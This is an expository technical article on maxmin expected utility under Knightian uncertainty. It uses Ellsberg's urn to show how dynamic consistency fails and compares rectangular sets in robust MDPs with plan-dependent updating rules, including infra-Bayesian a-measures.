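# Robust Markov decision processes, maxmin expected utility and dynamic consistency under Knightian uncertainty

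## Maxmin expected utility and the problem of abandoned plans

Decision theory usually assumes that an agent can assign a probability to every event that matters to it, and that it should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Often the agent has no sensible basis for these probabilities. An engineer with a few hundred logged failures may be able to conclude only that a part breaks between 2% and 5% of the time, and even a range is hard to defend for the outbreak of a war. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when the agent has no single probability distribution it is willing to rely on. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such situations from risk, where the agent knows the odds or can work them out.

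Maxmin expected utility is a standard, cautious rule for choosing under Knightian uncertainty. The agent holds a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The rule works well for a single choice. But when the agent makes a plan, learns something and has to choose again, it may want to abandon the plan it judged best at the start, even though it had planned for what it learned. Economists have argued over this problem for decades, and engineers meet it when they plan for a system whose behaviour they know only roughly.

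### The urn and the maxmin rule

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone draws one ball. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". In both cases they favour the bet whose odds they know, which wins on 30 balls in the first case and 60 in the second. No single distribution fits both choices. The first makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red, since green counts equally on both sides. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way and have no wish to change, and he described their behaviour as "deliberate and orderly".

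Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached its journal form in 1989, gave the rule that has since become standard:

V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] : p ∈ C }

Here f is an option, u(f) is the utility of its payoff, E_p is the expectation under the distribution p, and C is the agent's set of priors, the distributions over which it takes the worst case. Suppose the agent is confident that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. Its priors for red, blue and green are then (1/3, b, 2/3 − b), with b ranging from 1/6 to 1/2. With payoffs in units of utility, the four bets have the following values.

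| Bet | Pays on red, blue, green | Chance of winning | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0, 1, 0 | b | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1, 0, 1 | 1 − b | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule picks red in the first pair and "blue or green" in the second, as Ellsberg's subjects would.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences. Expected utility shares some of these conditions: the agent can rank all options without cycles, its ranking has no sudden jumps, and it never ranks one option below another if the first does at least as well in every state. Two others, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, distinguish the rule.

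Expected utility requires a strong independence condition. If the agent prefers f to g, it must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, whatever h is. The urn agent violates this condition. It prefers red to blue, but it prefers a coin toss between blue and green, which guarantees 1/3, to one between red and green, which guarantees only 1/4. Green hedges blue perfectly, because the two colours together make up a known sixty balls, but it does not hedge red. Certainty independence therefore requires the condition only when h pays the same in every state. A constant payoff cannot hedge anything, so mixing it in should not change the ranking. Uncertainty aversion is the condition that an agent indifferent between f and g likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since the two may hedge each other. Blue and green each guarantee 1/6, for example, while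 an even mixture of them guarantees 1/3.

The minimum in the formula follows from these two conditions. Certainty independence makes an option's value rise by c when every payoff rises by c, and double when every payoff doubles. Uncertainty aversion makes the value of a sum at least as large as the sum of the values. Gilboa and Schmeidler used a separation theorem to show that a value with these properties is the lowest expectation over some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, its preferences determine that set uniquely.

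C can also be read as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, rather than as a description of someone's psychology. Gilboa and Schmeidler offered this reading, under which the rule matches the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed for cases without a usable prior. Minimising the worst expected loss is equivalent to maximising the worst expected reward when loss is defined as negative reward. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also uses closed, convex sets of distributions and a minimax rule to introduce infra-Bayesianism, a framework from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment.

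### Robust Markov decision processes as a special case

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent acts in states, earns rewards and moves on with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The full table of these probabilities, P, is the transition kernel. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from everything the agent has seen so far. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

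R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and the expectation runs over the trajectories that π and P generate together. In an ordinary MDP the agent knows P and looks for the policy with the highest return.

In a robust MDP it knows only that P lies in some uncertainty set U. That set might contain every kernel whose entries lie within a small margin of the frequencies in a dataset. The agent then solves

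max over π of min { R(π, P) : P ∈ U }

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains that this problem is usually described as a game against "Nature", an imagined opponent who picks the worst kernel in the set. In his basic version, Nature picks once, before the process starts, and much depends on that timing.

In maxmin expected utility terms, a policy is an option, each kernel in U induces a prior over trajectories, and the discounted return is the utility. The distribution over trajectories depends on the policy as well as the kernel, so Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, associated a separate set of measures with each policy. Gilboa and Schmeidler's priors, however, concern states of the world that the agent's choice does not affect. The match becomes exact if a state of the world specifies where the agent would go next after every possible history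 and action. A kernel then fixes the probability of every state of the world whatever the agent does, and the policy and the state of the world together determine the trajectory and its return. The theory in *Robust dynamic programming* also builds explicitly on the economists' work on sets of priors.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors C is closed and convex, whereas an uncertainty set may contain just two kernels. This difference doesn't affect a policy's value. Expected utility is linear in the prior, so an average of priors never gives a lower expected utility than the worst of them. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, accordingly treats a set of priors and its closed convex hull as behaviourally equivalent.

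But the averaging must be done over distributions on trajectories, which is different from averaging kernels. An example of Grand-Clément's shows how much this can matter. At a start state, the agent takes one of two actions. Under one kernel, the first action always leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0; under the other kernel, these outcomes are swapped. The process then returns to the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tries an action at random, sees where it leads and then sticks to whichever action works can guarantee about 4.29. Averaging the two trajectory distributions is equivalent to choosing one kernel by a coin toss at the outset and keeping it, so the agent can still guarantee this amount. If the kernels are averaged instead, each action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 at every visit, independently of earlier visits. The agent then can't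 learn which action works, so every policy earns about 2.37, and adding the averaged kernel to U lowers the guarantee to that amount.

### When the news arrives

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, added an intermediate stage to the urn experiment. After the draw, the agent first learns whether the ball is green, and only later its exact colour. Let green pay 1 whatever the agent does. If the ball is not green, the agent bets on red or blue and wins 1 if the bet is right. Planning to bet on blue is therefore equivalent to holding a bet on "blue or green", and planning to bet on red is equivalent to holding one on "red or green".

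Leaving discounting aside, this is a small robust MDP. The process first moves to "green" with probability 2/3 − b or to "not green" with probability 1/3 + b. In "not green", a bet on red wins with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b) and a bet on blue with probability b/(1/3 + b). Both steps depend on the same unknown b, so the probability of green and the probability of blue in "not green" cannot vary independently.

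Stating the problem requires two principles and an updating rule. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to prefer a plan now if it would prefer that plan whatever it learned next, so that the best plan is still wanted when information arrives. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) lists three reasons theorists favour this principle: the agent never accepts packages of bets that are certain to lose money, information never has negative value, and the plan that is best at the start matches the one found by reasoning backwards from the end. Consequentialism requires that, after the agent observes an event, only payoffs that are still possible affect its ranking of options. The agent must therefore ignore the off-branch payoff, which is what the plan would have paid had the event not occurred. Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule separately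 to every distribution in the agent's set, and the agent then maximises its minimum expected utility over the updated distributions.

At the start, planning blue guarantees 2/3 and planning red guarantees 1/2, so the agent plans blue. It then learns that the ball is not green and updates each prior. The probability of red now ranges from 2/5 (when b is 1/2) to 2/3 (when b is 1/6), and the probability of blue from 1/3 to 3/5. Red now guarantees 2/5 and blue only 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

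The plan to bet on blue was safe because it also paid on green, and an urn with few blue balls had many green ones. The news that the ball is not green removes this protection, so the bet on blue could now do badly if blue balls are scarce. This news was neither unwelcome nor unforeseen. Red is better after it, and both plans pay 1 if the ball is green, yet blue was better beforehand. Dynamic consistency forbids this combination of preferences.

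The switch leaves the agent worse off by its own criterion. An agent that will always switch effectively holds "red or green" from the start, which guarantees it 1/2 when it could have had 2/3. If it foresaw this, it would give up any amount below 1/6 to lock in its bet on blue, or to avoid the news altogether. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) cite aversion to information as one of several absurdities that follow from treating Ellsberg's choices as rational, and they take this as a reason to doubt the whole approach.

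### Why a cleverer updating rule does not help

Prior-by-prior updating may seem to cause the reversal. One alternative, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. In the urn example, observing "not green" leaves only the prior with b = 1/2, so the agent assigns probability 3/5 to blue and 2/5 to red. It still chooses blue, and the reversal disappears.

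The problem returns when the off-branch payoff changes so that green pays 0. Planning red then guarantees 1/3 and planning blue 1/6, so the agent plans red, but when it learns "not green" it updates by maximum likelihood and switches to blue. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a pair of problems like this to show that the difficulty is general. Once the agent knows that the ball is not green, the two problems offer the same bets with the same payoffs, so an agent that considers only what is still possible must treat them alike, even though its best plans for them differ.

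The argument has a loophole if a rule leaves the agent exactly indifferent between red and blue, because an indifferent agent can follow either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff closed it by adding a hedge. Suppose the agent in the 90-ball urn example can also take 0.55 for certain after learning "not green". The hedge doesn't change the best plans at the start. When green pays 0, it guarantees 0.275, against 1/3 for red, and when green pays 1, it guarantees 0.625, against 2/3 for blue. But sticking to red after the news requires every updated prior to give red a probability of at least 0.55, and sticking to blue requires the same for blue. No set of updated priors can meet both requirements, because the probabilities of red and blue must sum to 1.

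People in this position seem more willing to abandon the plan than to consider payoffs from the branch that did not occur. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 157 subjects bet on the colour of a numbered card drawn from a bag of 200. They first chose one colour for odd numbers and one for even numbers, then chose again after learning whether the card's number was odd or even. Before learning this, they could hedge by choosing blue for odd and yellow for even, but afterwards they could no longer hedge. About a third of the subjects were ambiguity averse, and they violated dynamic consistency roughly twice as often as consequentialism. This result describes behaviour and does not settle which principle an agent ought to keep. The test of consequentialism also assumed that subjects saw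 two separately filled bags as alike.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill disputes that the choice is forced, because the usual argument assumes that the contingencies an agent plans for correspond to objective resolutions of uncertainty. Others agree that it is forced and give up dynamic consistency, keeping prior-by-prior updating and accepting the reversals. Epstein and Schneider object that such a theory does not explain behaviour unless it includes an account of how the earlier and later selves settle their conflict.

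On the standard understanding of contingencies, then, a maxmin agent cannot have the freedom to hold any set of priors, consequentialism and dynamic consistency all at once. Epstein and Schneider, and most later work on robust MDPs, allow only "rectangular" sets, which contain every combination of the agent's beliefs about the next step with its beliefs about what follows. The urn's set is not rectangular. The alternative is to allow any set and give up consequentialism, as the economist Mark Machina urged in 1989. Hanany and Klibanoff worked out updating rules of this kind for maxmin agents, and infra-Bayesianism also takes this approach. In both, the agent's update depends on the plan it was following and on what that plan would have paid if the ball had been green.

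## The first answer: allow only rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism and dynamic consistency but restrict which sets of priors an agent may hold. They argue that an agent that could commit to a plan would need only its initial ranking of plans, and a later change of mind would do no harm. Most agents cannot commit in this way. A household that plans its savings for thirty years decides again every year, so its behaviour depends on its preferences at every later date. Dynamic consistency connects those preferences to one another.

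Dynamic consistency might also determine how an agent should update. In expected utility theory, it requires the agent to use Bayes' rule, and Epstein and Schneider regard this as a compelling argument for the rule. Theorists had proposed several rules for updating sets of priors without agreeing on one, so Epstein and Schneider imposed dynamic consistency on maxmin agents to see whether it would again require a particular rule. They derived prior-by-prior updating, the rule that led the urn agent to abandon its plan, but only for sets of priors on which it never causes a reversal.

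### Building a rectangular set

Information arrives in steps, so the possible histories form a tree. At each node, a prior consists of a one-step-ahead belief, which gives the probabilities of the nodes that could come next, and a conditional belief for each of those nodes, which covers everything that follows. Multiplying these parts together gives back the prior.

A set of priors is rectangular if, at every node, any of its one-step-ahead beliefs combined with any selection of its conditional beliefs gives a distribution that already belongs to the set. In symbols, for every node n,

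C(n) = { Σₖ m(k)·pₖ : m ∈ M(n), and pₖ ∈ C(k) for each next node k }

Here C(n) is the set of updated priors at n, and M(n) is the set of their one-step-ahead beliefs. The belief m may come from one prior and each pₖ from a different one. Every set of priors lies inside the right-hand side, since each prior is a combination of its own parts. Rectangularity also requires the set to contain every combination of parts from different priors.

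In the urn, the agent first learns whether the ball is green. Its one-step-ahead belief is a probability of green between 1/6 and 1/2, and its conditional belief is a probability of red, given "not green", between 2/5 and 2/3. Across the original priors, these two probabilities rise together, from their lowest values in an urn with 45 blue balls to their highest in an urn with 15. On a graph with one probability on each axis, the original set is a curve joining two opposite corners of a rectangle, and the rectangular hull is the whole rectangle.

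A modeller can build such a set by working backwards. The modeller first chooses a set of one-step-ahead beliefs at every node, in any way that seems reasonable. One step before the end, these beliefs are the whole set. At each earlier node, the formula combines the one-step-ahead beliefs with the sets already built for the nodes that follow. The result contains every distribution whose one-step-ahead beliefs are among those chosen, and it is the only rectangular set with exactly these one-step-ahead beliefs. If the modeller takes the beliefs from an existing set of priors, the result is that set's rectangular hull. The agent can thus hold any beliefs about the next step, but its set of priors cannot link the beliefs at one step to those at another.

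### Why dynamic consistency requires it

Epstein and Schneider place five axioms on the agent's preferences over consumption streams. The first two require consequentialism and Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions at every node. The third requires the agent to rank options that involve only known odds in the same way at every date and node. The fourth is dynamic consistency. The fifth, which they adopt for simplicity, rules out events that the agent treats as impossible.

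Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the agent has a utility function u, a discount factor β and a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors that all give every event positive probability, and ranks plans at each node by their lowest expected discounted utility over the priors updated one by one. The preferences determine β and the set of priors uniquely. The value of a plan then obeys a recursion:

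V_t = min { E_m[ u(c_t) + βV_(t+1) ] : m ∈ M_t }

where c_t is consumption at date t and M_t is the set of one-step-ahead beliefs at the current node. The minimum covers only the next step, because V_(t+1) already includes the later worst cases. Dynamic consistency follows at once, since a plan with a higher V_(t+1) at every next node can't have a lower V_t.

Conversely, dynamic consistency implies that the set of priors is rectangular. Under dynamic consistency, today's value depends only on current consumption and the values at the next nodes, and it rises with those values. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions then make today's value a minimum over some set of one-step-ahead beliefs. Each of the next values is itself a minimum over conditional beliefs, so nesting the two gives a minimum over every combination of one-step-ahead and conditional beliefs. The set of all these combinations therefore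 represents the same preferences as the original set of priors. Preferences determine the closed, convex set of priors uniquely, so the two sets are equal and the original set is rectangular.

The result is simpler to state when consumption takes place only at the end. Maxmin preferences are then dynamically consistent if and only if each set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates it prior by prior. Sarin and Wakker had already observed in 1998, in a less general setting, that rectangular sets imply dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that Wakai independently reached a similar characterisation.

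### The price in the urn

An agent betting on the urn that wants dynamic consistency must replace its original priors with their rectangular hull. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) worked out how this affects the two bets that pay on green. The table also includes the two bets that do not pay on green.

| Bet | Guaranteed value, original set | Guaranteed value, rectangular hull |
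|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green (planning red) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green (planning blue) | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The agent now plans to bet on red from the start and still wants red when it learns that the ball is not green. But it also prefers "red or green" to "blue or green", which reverses one of the two choices that Ellsberg's urn was meant to illustrate.

The value of 4/9 comes from a prior that combines the lowest probability of green, 1/6, with the highest probability of red given "not green", 2/3. In a 90-ball urn, this would mean 50 red balls, 25 blue and 15 green, although the agent knows that exactly 30 are red. Priors in the hull imply anywhere from 18 to 50 red balls. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* uses the same urn to warn about rectangularity, which would require an independent copy of the urn to determine the second step. Iyengar calls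 the resulting prior very counterintuitive.

No other rectangular set would allow Ellsberg's choices either. As in Hanany and Klibanoff's argument, a consequentialist agent that learns the ball is not green must rank the bets the same way in both pairs. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to have the same ranking before it learns this, so it can't favour red in one pair and blue in the other.

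The rectangular hull removes the conflict by making the agent prefer from the outset what it would otherwise have switched to. The agent therefore still loses the guarantee of 2/3.

Bastianello and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hull. They picture the set of priors as a panel of experts, each with a veto, so that the panel judges each policy by its most pessimistic member's opinion. To avoid dynamic inconsistency, the panel admits new experts under two conditions. The enlarged panel must value simple bets on the coming news as the old panel did, and after the news it must respect every comparison on which the old panel agreed. The rectangular hull is the largest panel that meets both conditions. This is a principled way to enlarge a panel whose members disagree about separate matters, but in the urn it gives a veto to someone who believes there are 50 red balls, when every original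 member put the number at 30.

The hull also depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is green. Every original prior gives red a probability of 1/3, so the one-step-ahead belief is unique, and combining it with any conditional belief about blue and green gives a prior already in the set. The original set is therefore rectangular for this order, and the agent keeps both of Ellsberg's choices and never regrets them. The hull built for news about green is not rectangular for news about red. The agent's set of priors must therefore depend on which colour it will hear about first, even when its knowledge of the urn is the same.

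### Epstein and Schneider's reply

That would be absurd if the set of priors listed the urns the agent thinks possible. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set represents the agent's preferences and reflects how it reasons, including any backward induction. They treat the probability laws the agent considers possible as a separate set, which does not reflect that reasoning.

Their example, common in economic work on robust control, is the set of all distributions whose relative entropy with respect to a reference model is at most a fixed amount. This set isn't rectangular. An agent who thinks exactly these distributions are possible could still work out the one-step-ahead beliefs they imply and plan backwards from the end. It would then behave as if it held the rectangular hull. The authors know of no intuitive choice that conflicts with using the hull in this case, though they admit they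 cannot prove that none exists.

Under this reply, an agent could act on the hull without believing in 50 red balls, but the resulting choice in the urn is no more attractive. The agent still turns down a bet that wins on exactly 60 balls for one that wins on somewhere between 45 and 75. Epstein and Schneider concede that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency "problematic" in such settings. They trace the difficulty to firm preferences between bets that the next piece of news will not decide. No set of one-step-ahead beliefs can express such preferences.

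They argue that many applications in macroeconomics and finance are different because the modeller starts with knowledge about the next step. In their ambiguous random walk, a quantity starts at zero and moves up or down by one in each period. The agent knows only that the probability of an upward move lies between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ measures the ambiguity. If the same interval applies after every history, working backwards gives a rectangular set directly, and when κ = 0 the set contains only the ordinary random walk. The interval can also vary with the history, so the model can represent learning.

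Even here, a modeller should check what the set means. Suppose κ is 0.2, so the probability of an upward move lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and consider a bet that the walk is back at zero after two steps. If one unknown probability governed both steps, the bet would win with probability at least 0.48. Under the rectangular set, the minimum is only 0.4, because an upward move can be more likely after a rise and less likely after a fall. This lower minimum is sensible if separate influences act on each step, but too cautious if both steps are tosses of the same biased coin.

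### The robust Bellman equation

Robust MDPs also usually start from one-step-ahead beliefs, since a transition kernel is a table of them. *Robust dynamic programming* (2005) took its rectangularity assumption from Epstein and Schneider. Nilim and El Ghaoui published their own treatment the same year, and Shapiro, in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, finds the same notion implicit in it.

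Researchers now distinguish two versions of rectangularity. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it is a product of sets, one for each state-action pair, so nature's choice for one pair never restricts its choice for another. It is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only, so the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

The state "not green" shows the difference between s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. The probabilities of winning a bet on red and a bet on blue sum to 1 there, so if red wins with probability 2/5, blue wins with probability 3/5. An s-rectangular model can keep this constraint. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets then guarantees a 1/2 chance of winning, more than either bet guarantees alone. (The plans compared earlier exclude such coin tosses.) An sa-rectangular model drops the constraint, so nature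 can give red its lowest probability, 2/5, and blue its lowest, 1/3, at the same time. The coin toss then guarantees only 11/30, and the agent does better to bet on red, which guarantees 2/5. In general, the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, whereas for a compact sa-rectangular set some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The counterpart of Epstein and Schneider's recursion is the robust Bellman equation:

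v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P ∈ U of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ]

Here v(s) is the value of state s, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of then moving to s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. For an sa-rectangular set, the agent can find the worst case for each action and pick the action whose worst case is best.

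We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for v, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess and repeating. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, then for any fixed policy and kernel the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, since the probabilities add up to 1 and γ multiplies the guesses. Taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen that gap. Each round therefore shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, and the guesses converge to a unique solution v*. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size.

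If the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, v* is the highest return the agent can guarantee from each state. A single stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, achieves this return from every starting state. Iyengar's experiments suggest that the computation is practical. On random problems with 500 states, each round took about twice as long as in an ordinary MDP. For three generated stopping problems, Iyengar built uncertainty sets from 95% confidence regions around estimated probabilities. The robust policies earned about 15% less than the standard ones if the estimates were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case.

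### When the equation gives the right value

The contraction argument doesn't use rectangularity, so the equation has a solution for every compact uncertainty set. But the equation takes the worst kernel separately in each state, which amounts to replacing the set with its s-rectangular hull. An engineer can therefore compute v* without noticing that it is the value for the hull rather than for the original set. For the plan to bet on blue in the urn, the equation gives the hull's 4/9 instead of 2/3.

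Iyengar asserted in a remark that the equation characterises the robust value only under rectangularity. Grand-Clément proved a precise version in notes of November 2026. For a compact uncertainty set U, the equation's solution v* gives the highest guaranteed return over the convex hull of U, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, if and only if the convex hull is s-rectangular. The convex hull contains the kernels in U and all their averages.

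One direction is the result for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets. To prove the other direction, let γ be 0, so that only the first reward counts, and let the process start in each state with equal probability. Choose any linear objective, which assigns a number to each possible transition. Grand-Clément shows how to turn this objective into rewards for which picking actions uniformly at random is optimal. The Bellman equation then gives the average of the states' separate minima, while the true value is the minimum of the average, with the same kernel used in all states. If these two values are equal, a single kernel must attain every state's minimum.

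Suppose this holds for every linear objective, but the convex hull is not a product over states. Then some kernel assembled state by state from members of the hull lies outside it. A hyperplane separates that kernel from the hull, so some linear objective has a lower minimum over assembled kernels than over the hull. This contradicts the first step.

The theorem concerns the convex hull, which can matter a great deal. In Grand-Clément's earlier example, two kernels swap the effects of two actions, and their convex hull is s-rectangular. The equation then gives the lower of the two guarantees, which is correct only if nature can also use averages of the two kernels.

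Rectangularity is necessary as well as sufficient in both this theorem and the 2003 one, but their assumptions and conclusions differ. Epstein and Schneider assume dynamic consistency of preferences over all plans and derive a set of distributions over states of the world. Grand-Clément starts from a set of kernels, assumes nothing about preferences after news arrives, and shows when an equation gives the best guarantee. He also takes products over the states of the MDP rather than the nodes of a tree. An agent that returns to a state is at a new node, where a rectangular set of priors allows new transition probabilities but a fixed kernel does not. Whether this difference matters depends on when nature chooses the transition probabilities.

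The theorem also requires the equation to hold for all rewards, which is a strong condition. Shapiro calls a set of priors rectangular for a class of objectives if taking the worst case step by step gives the same value as taking it once, for every objective in the class. Few sets are rectangular for every objective, but some are rectangular for a useful class. Suppose each period's income is independent of the others, lies in a known interval and has a known mean, and that the agent's total reward is a concave function of these incomes. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the two ends of the interval in every period, whatever happened before. Taking the worst case step by step therefore gives the same value as taking it once, and the agent can plan backwards without enlarging its set of priors.

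## The second answer: keep every set of priors and let updating depend on the plan

The urn agent's best plan is to bet on blue if green pays 1 and on red if green pays 0. The agent can carry out this plan in both problems and keep its original set of priors if it still takes green's payoff into account after learning that the ball is not green, but it then gives up consequentialism.

### Filling in the missing branch

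In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) derived an agent's preferences after an event from the preferences it already had. Suppose the agent learns that E has occurred and must choose between f and g. It fills in some payoff h for the case where E did not occur, and compares the two completed options by their original worst-case values:

f is at least as good as g after E if V(f on E, h otherwise) ≥ V(g on E, h otherwise)

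An expected utility maximiser can choose any h, because h adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options. For a maxmin agent, the choice of h matters because h may hedge one option and not the other.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler used the same h for every decision, which keeps their rule consequentialist. They favoured setting h to the best possible prize, which gives maximum likelihood updating. The agent then treats the news as a disappointment, which suits its pessimism. Setting h to the worst possible prize gives a different rule, "naive Bayes", which divides each guaranteed probability by the guaranteed probability of E.

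Prior-by-prior updating fits the same pattern. Pires derived it from a condition that amounts to filling in the sure payoff that the agent finds exactly as good as f after E. For example, prior-by-prior updating values a bet on red at 2/5 after "not green", and an option that pays 1 on red and 2/5 on green is indeed worth 2/5 at the start. Horie (2007), in *A General Update Rule for Convex Capacities*, combined all three choices in one formula, which gives these values for the urn:

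| Payoff filled in for green | Updating rule | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prize, 1 | Maximum likelihood | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Worst prize, 0 | Naive Bayes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The bet's own updated value | Prior-by-prior | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Each rule ranks red and blue the same way regardless of what green would have paid, so each leads the agent to abandon the best plan in one of the two problems. The obvious repair is to use what the agent's own plan would have paid on green. Machina's 1989 argument suggests this repair, and Hanany and Klibanoff trace the explicit rule to a 1992 paper by Machina and Schmeidler.

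### Why the best plan survives

Suppose the agent's plan is the best one available and pays h if E does not occur. After E, the agent considers switching to another continuation f. Under the rule, it compares the plan with "f on E, h otherwise". That combination was also available at the start, and the agent judged it no better than the plan it chose, so it has no reason to switch. The argument uses no property of the set of priors, so it works for every set.

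In the urn, let green pay x, with x between 0 and 1. Planning to bet on red guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 + x/6, and planning to bet on blue guarantees 1/6 + x/2. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue if x is above 1/2 and on red if it is below, and keeps to that plan after hearing "not green". Two agents with the same priors, news and available bets can thus choose differently because of a payoff that neither can now receive, which violates consequentialism.

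An agent following this rule will keep to the best plan once it has it, but the rule does not help the agent find that plan. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result before betting on the colour of a ball from the urn. A winning bet on blue or green pays 1, and a winning bet on red pays 0.9. The best plan is to bet on blue after heads and green after tails, which guarantees 1/3 because the two bets hedge each other. Betting on red in both cases guarantees only 0.3, but an agent that already plans to do so will not switch. Changing the bet to blue after heads while keeping red after tails would lower the guarantee to about 0.23, and every other single change would also lower it.

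The agent therefore prefers red after either result, although it prefers the other plan beforehand. This violates full dynamic consistency. Updating this way guarantees only that the best plan remains best. To find that plan, the agent must compare whole plans at the outset, whereas an agent with a rectangular set can work backwards one step at a time. With two actions at each of 20 decision points, there are more than a million plans to compare.

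### Staying within maxmin expected utility

An agent that updates in this way may stop being a maxmin agent. When green pays 1, the agent bets on blue after "not green". If the prizes for red and blue are tripled but green still pays 1, the agent bets on red, because planning red has a minimum expected payoff of 7/6 and planning blue has a minimum of 1. A maxmin ranking never changes when every payoff still possible is multiplied by the same positive number, so no set of updated priors can represent these preferences.

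Hanany and Klibanoff wanted an agent that sticks to its best plan and is still a maxmin agent after updating. They apply Bayes' rule to some of the priors and discard the rest. The agent must keep at least one prior under which no available alternative with the same off-branch payoffs beats the plan. It may also keep any other prior that, after updating, gives the plan at least as high an expected utility as the first does. Hanany and Klibanoff single out the rule that keeps as many priors as possible, because it departs least from prior-by-prior updating.

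If green pays 1 and the plan is to bet on blue, this rule keeps the priors with at least 30 blue balls, and the updated probability of blue ranges from 1/2 to 3/5. If green pays 0 and the plan is to bet on red, it keeps the priors with at most 30 blue balls, and the updated probability of red ranges from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent sticks to its plan in both cases. But the evidence is the same in both, and in the second the agent discards exactly the priors that made this evidence most likely. The updated set is therefore better understood as whatever set makes a maxmin agent carry out its plan than as a description of what the agent has learned about the urn.

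The updated set also has to depend on the menu. If the agent can take 0.55 for certain instead of betting, it sticks to blue only if it discards every urn with fewer than 37 blue balls. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no rule of this kind can depend on the event and the chosen plan alone. They also showed that their requirement can hardly be strengthened, because no maxmin updating rule can always preserve the agent's ranking of all the available plans, or always prevent a strict preference for the best plan from becoming indifference. They argue that a reversal can do harm only when it concerns the plan the agent is following, so the weaker requirement covers the cases that matter.

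### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism instead keeps the ranking that the plan implies and broadens the notion of a belief to represent it. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy wanted a theory of learning agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. They wanted an agent to be able to know some regularity of its environment and assume the worst about the rest. A set of probability distributions can express this, but they found no good way to update such a set, because the agent also has to track the expected utility it would have collected on branches it can no longer reach.

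They therefore attach that amount to each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, c), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and c is a constant, with neither λ nor c negative. It assigns an option f the value

λE_μ[f] + c

An ordinary prior is an a-measure with λ = 1 and c = 0. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that satisfies some technical conditions, and the value of f is the lowest value that any member of the set assigns to it. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

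Suppose the agent observes an event, and let L be 1 where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere. If h is what the plan pays, each a-measure changes as follows:

(λμ, c) → (λμ restricted to L, c + λE_μ[(1 − L)h])

The first part drops the probability of everything that did not happen, without scaling the remainder back up to 1. The second part adds the expected payoff from the dropped branches to the constant. In the urn, with green paying 1, the two extreme priors become:

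| Blue balls | Weight left on red, blue | Constant | Value of red | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 45 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The constant is larger for the urn with more green balls, which preserves the hedge that prior-by-prior updating loses. After the news, the lowest values remain 1/2 for red and 2/3 for blue.

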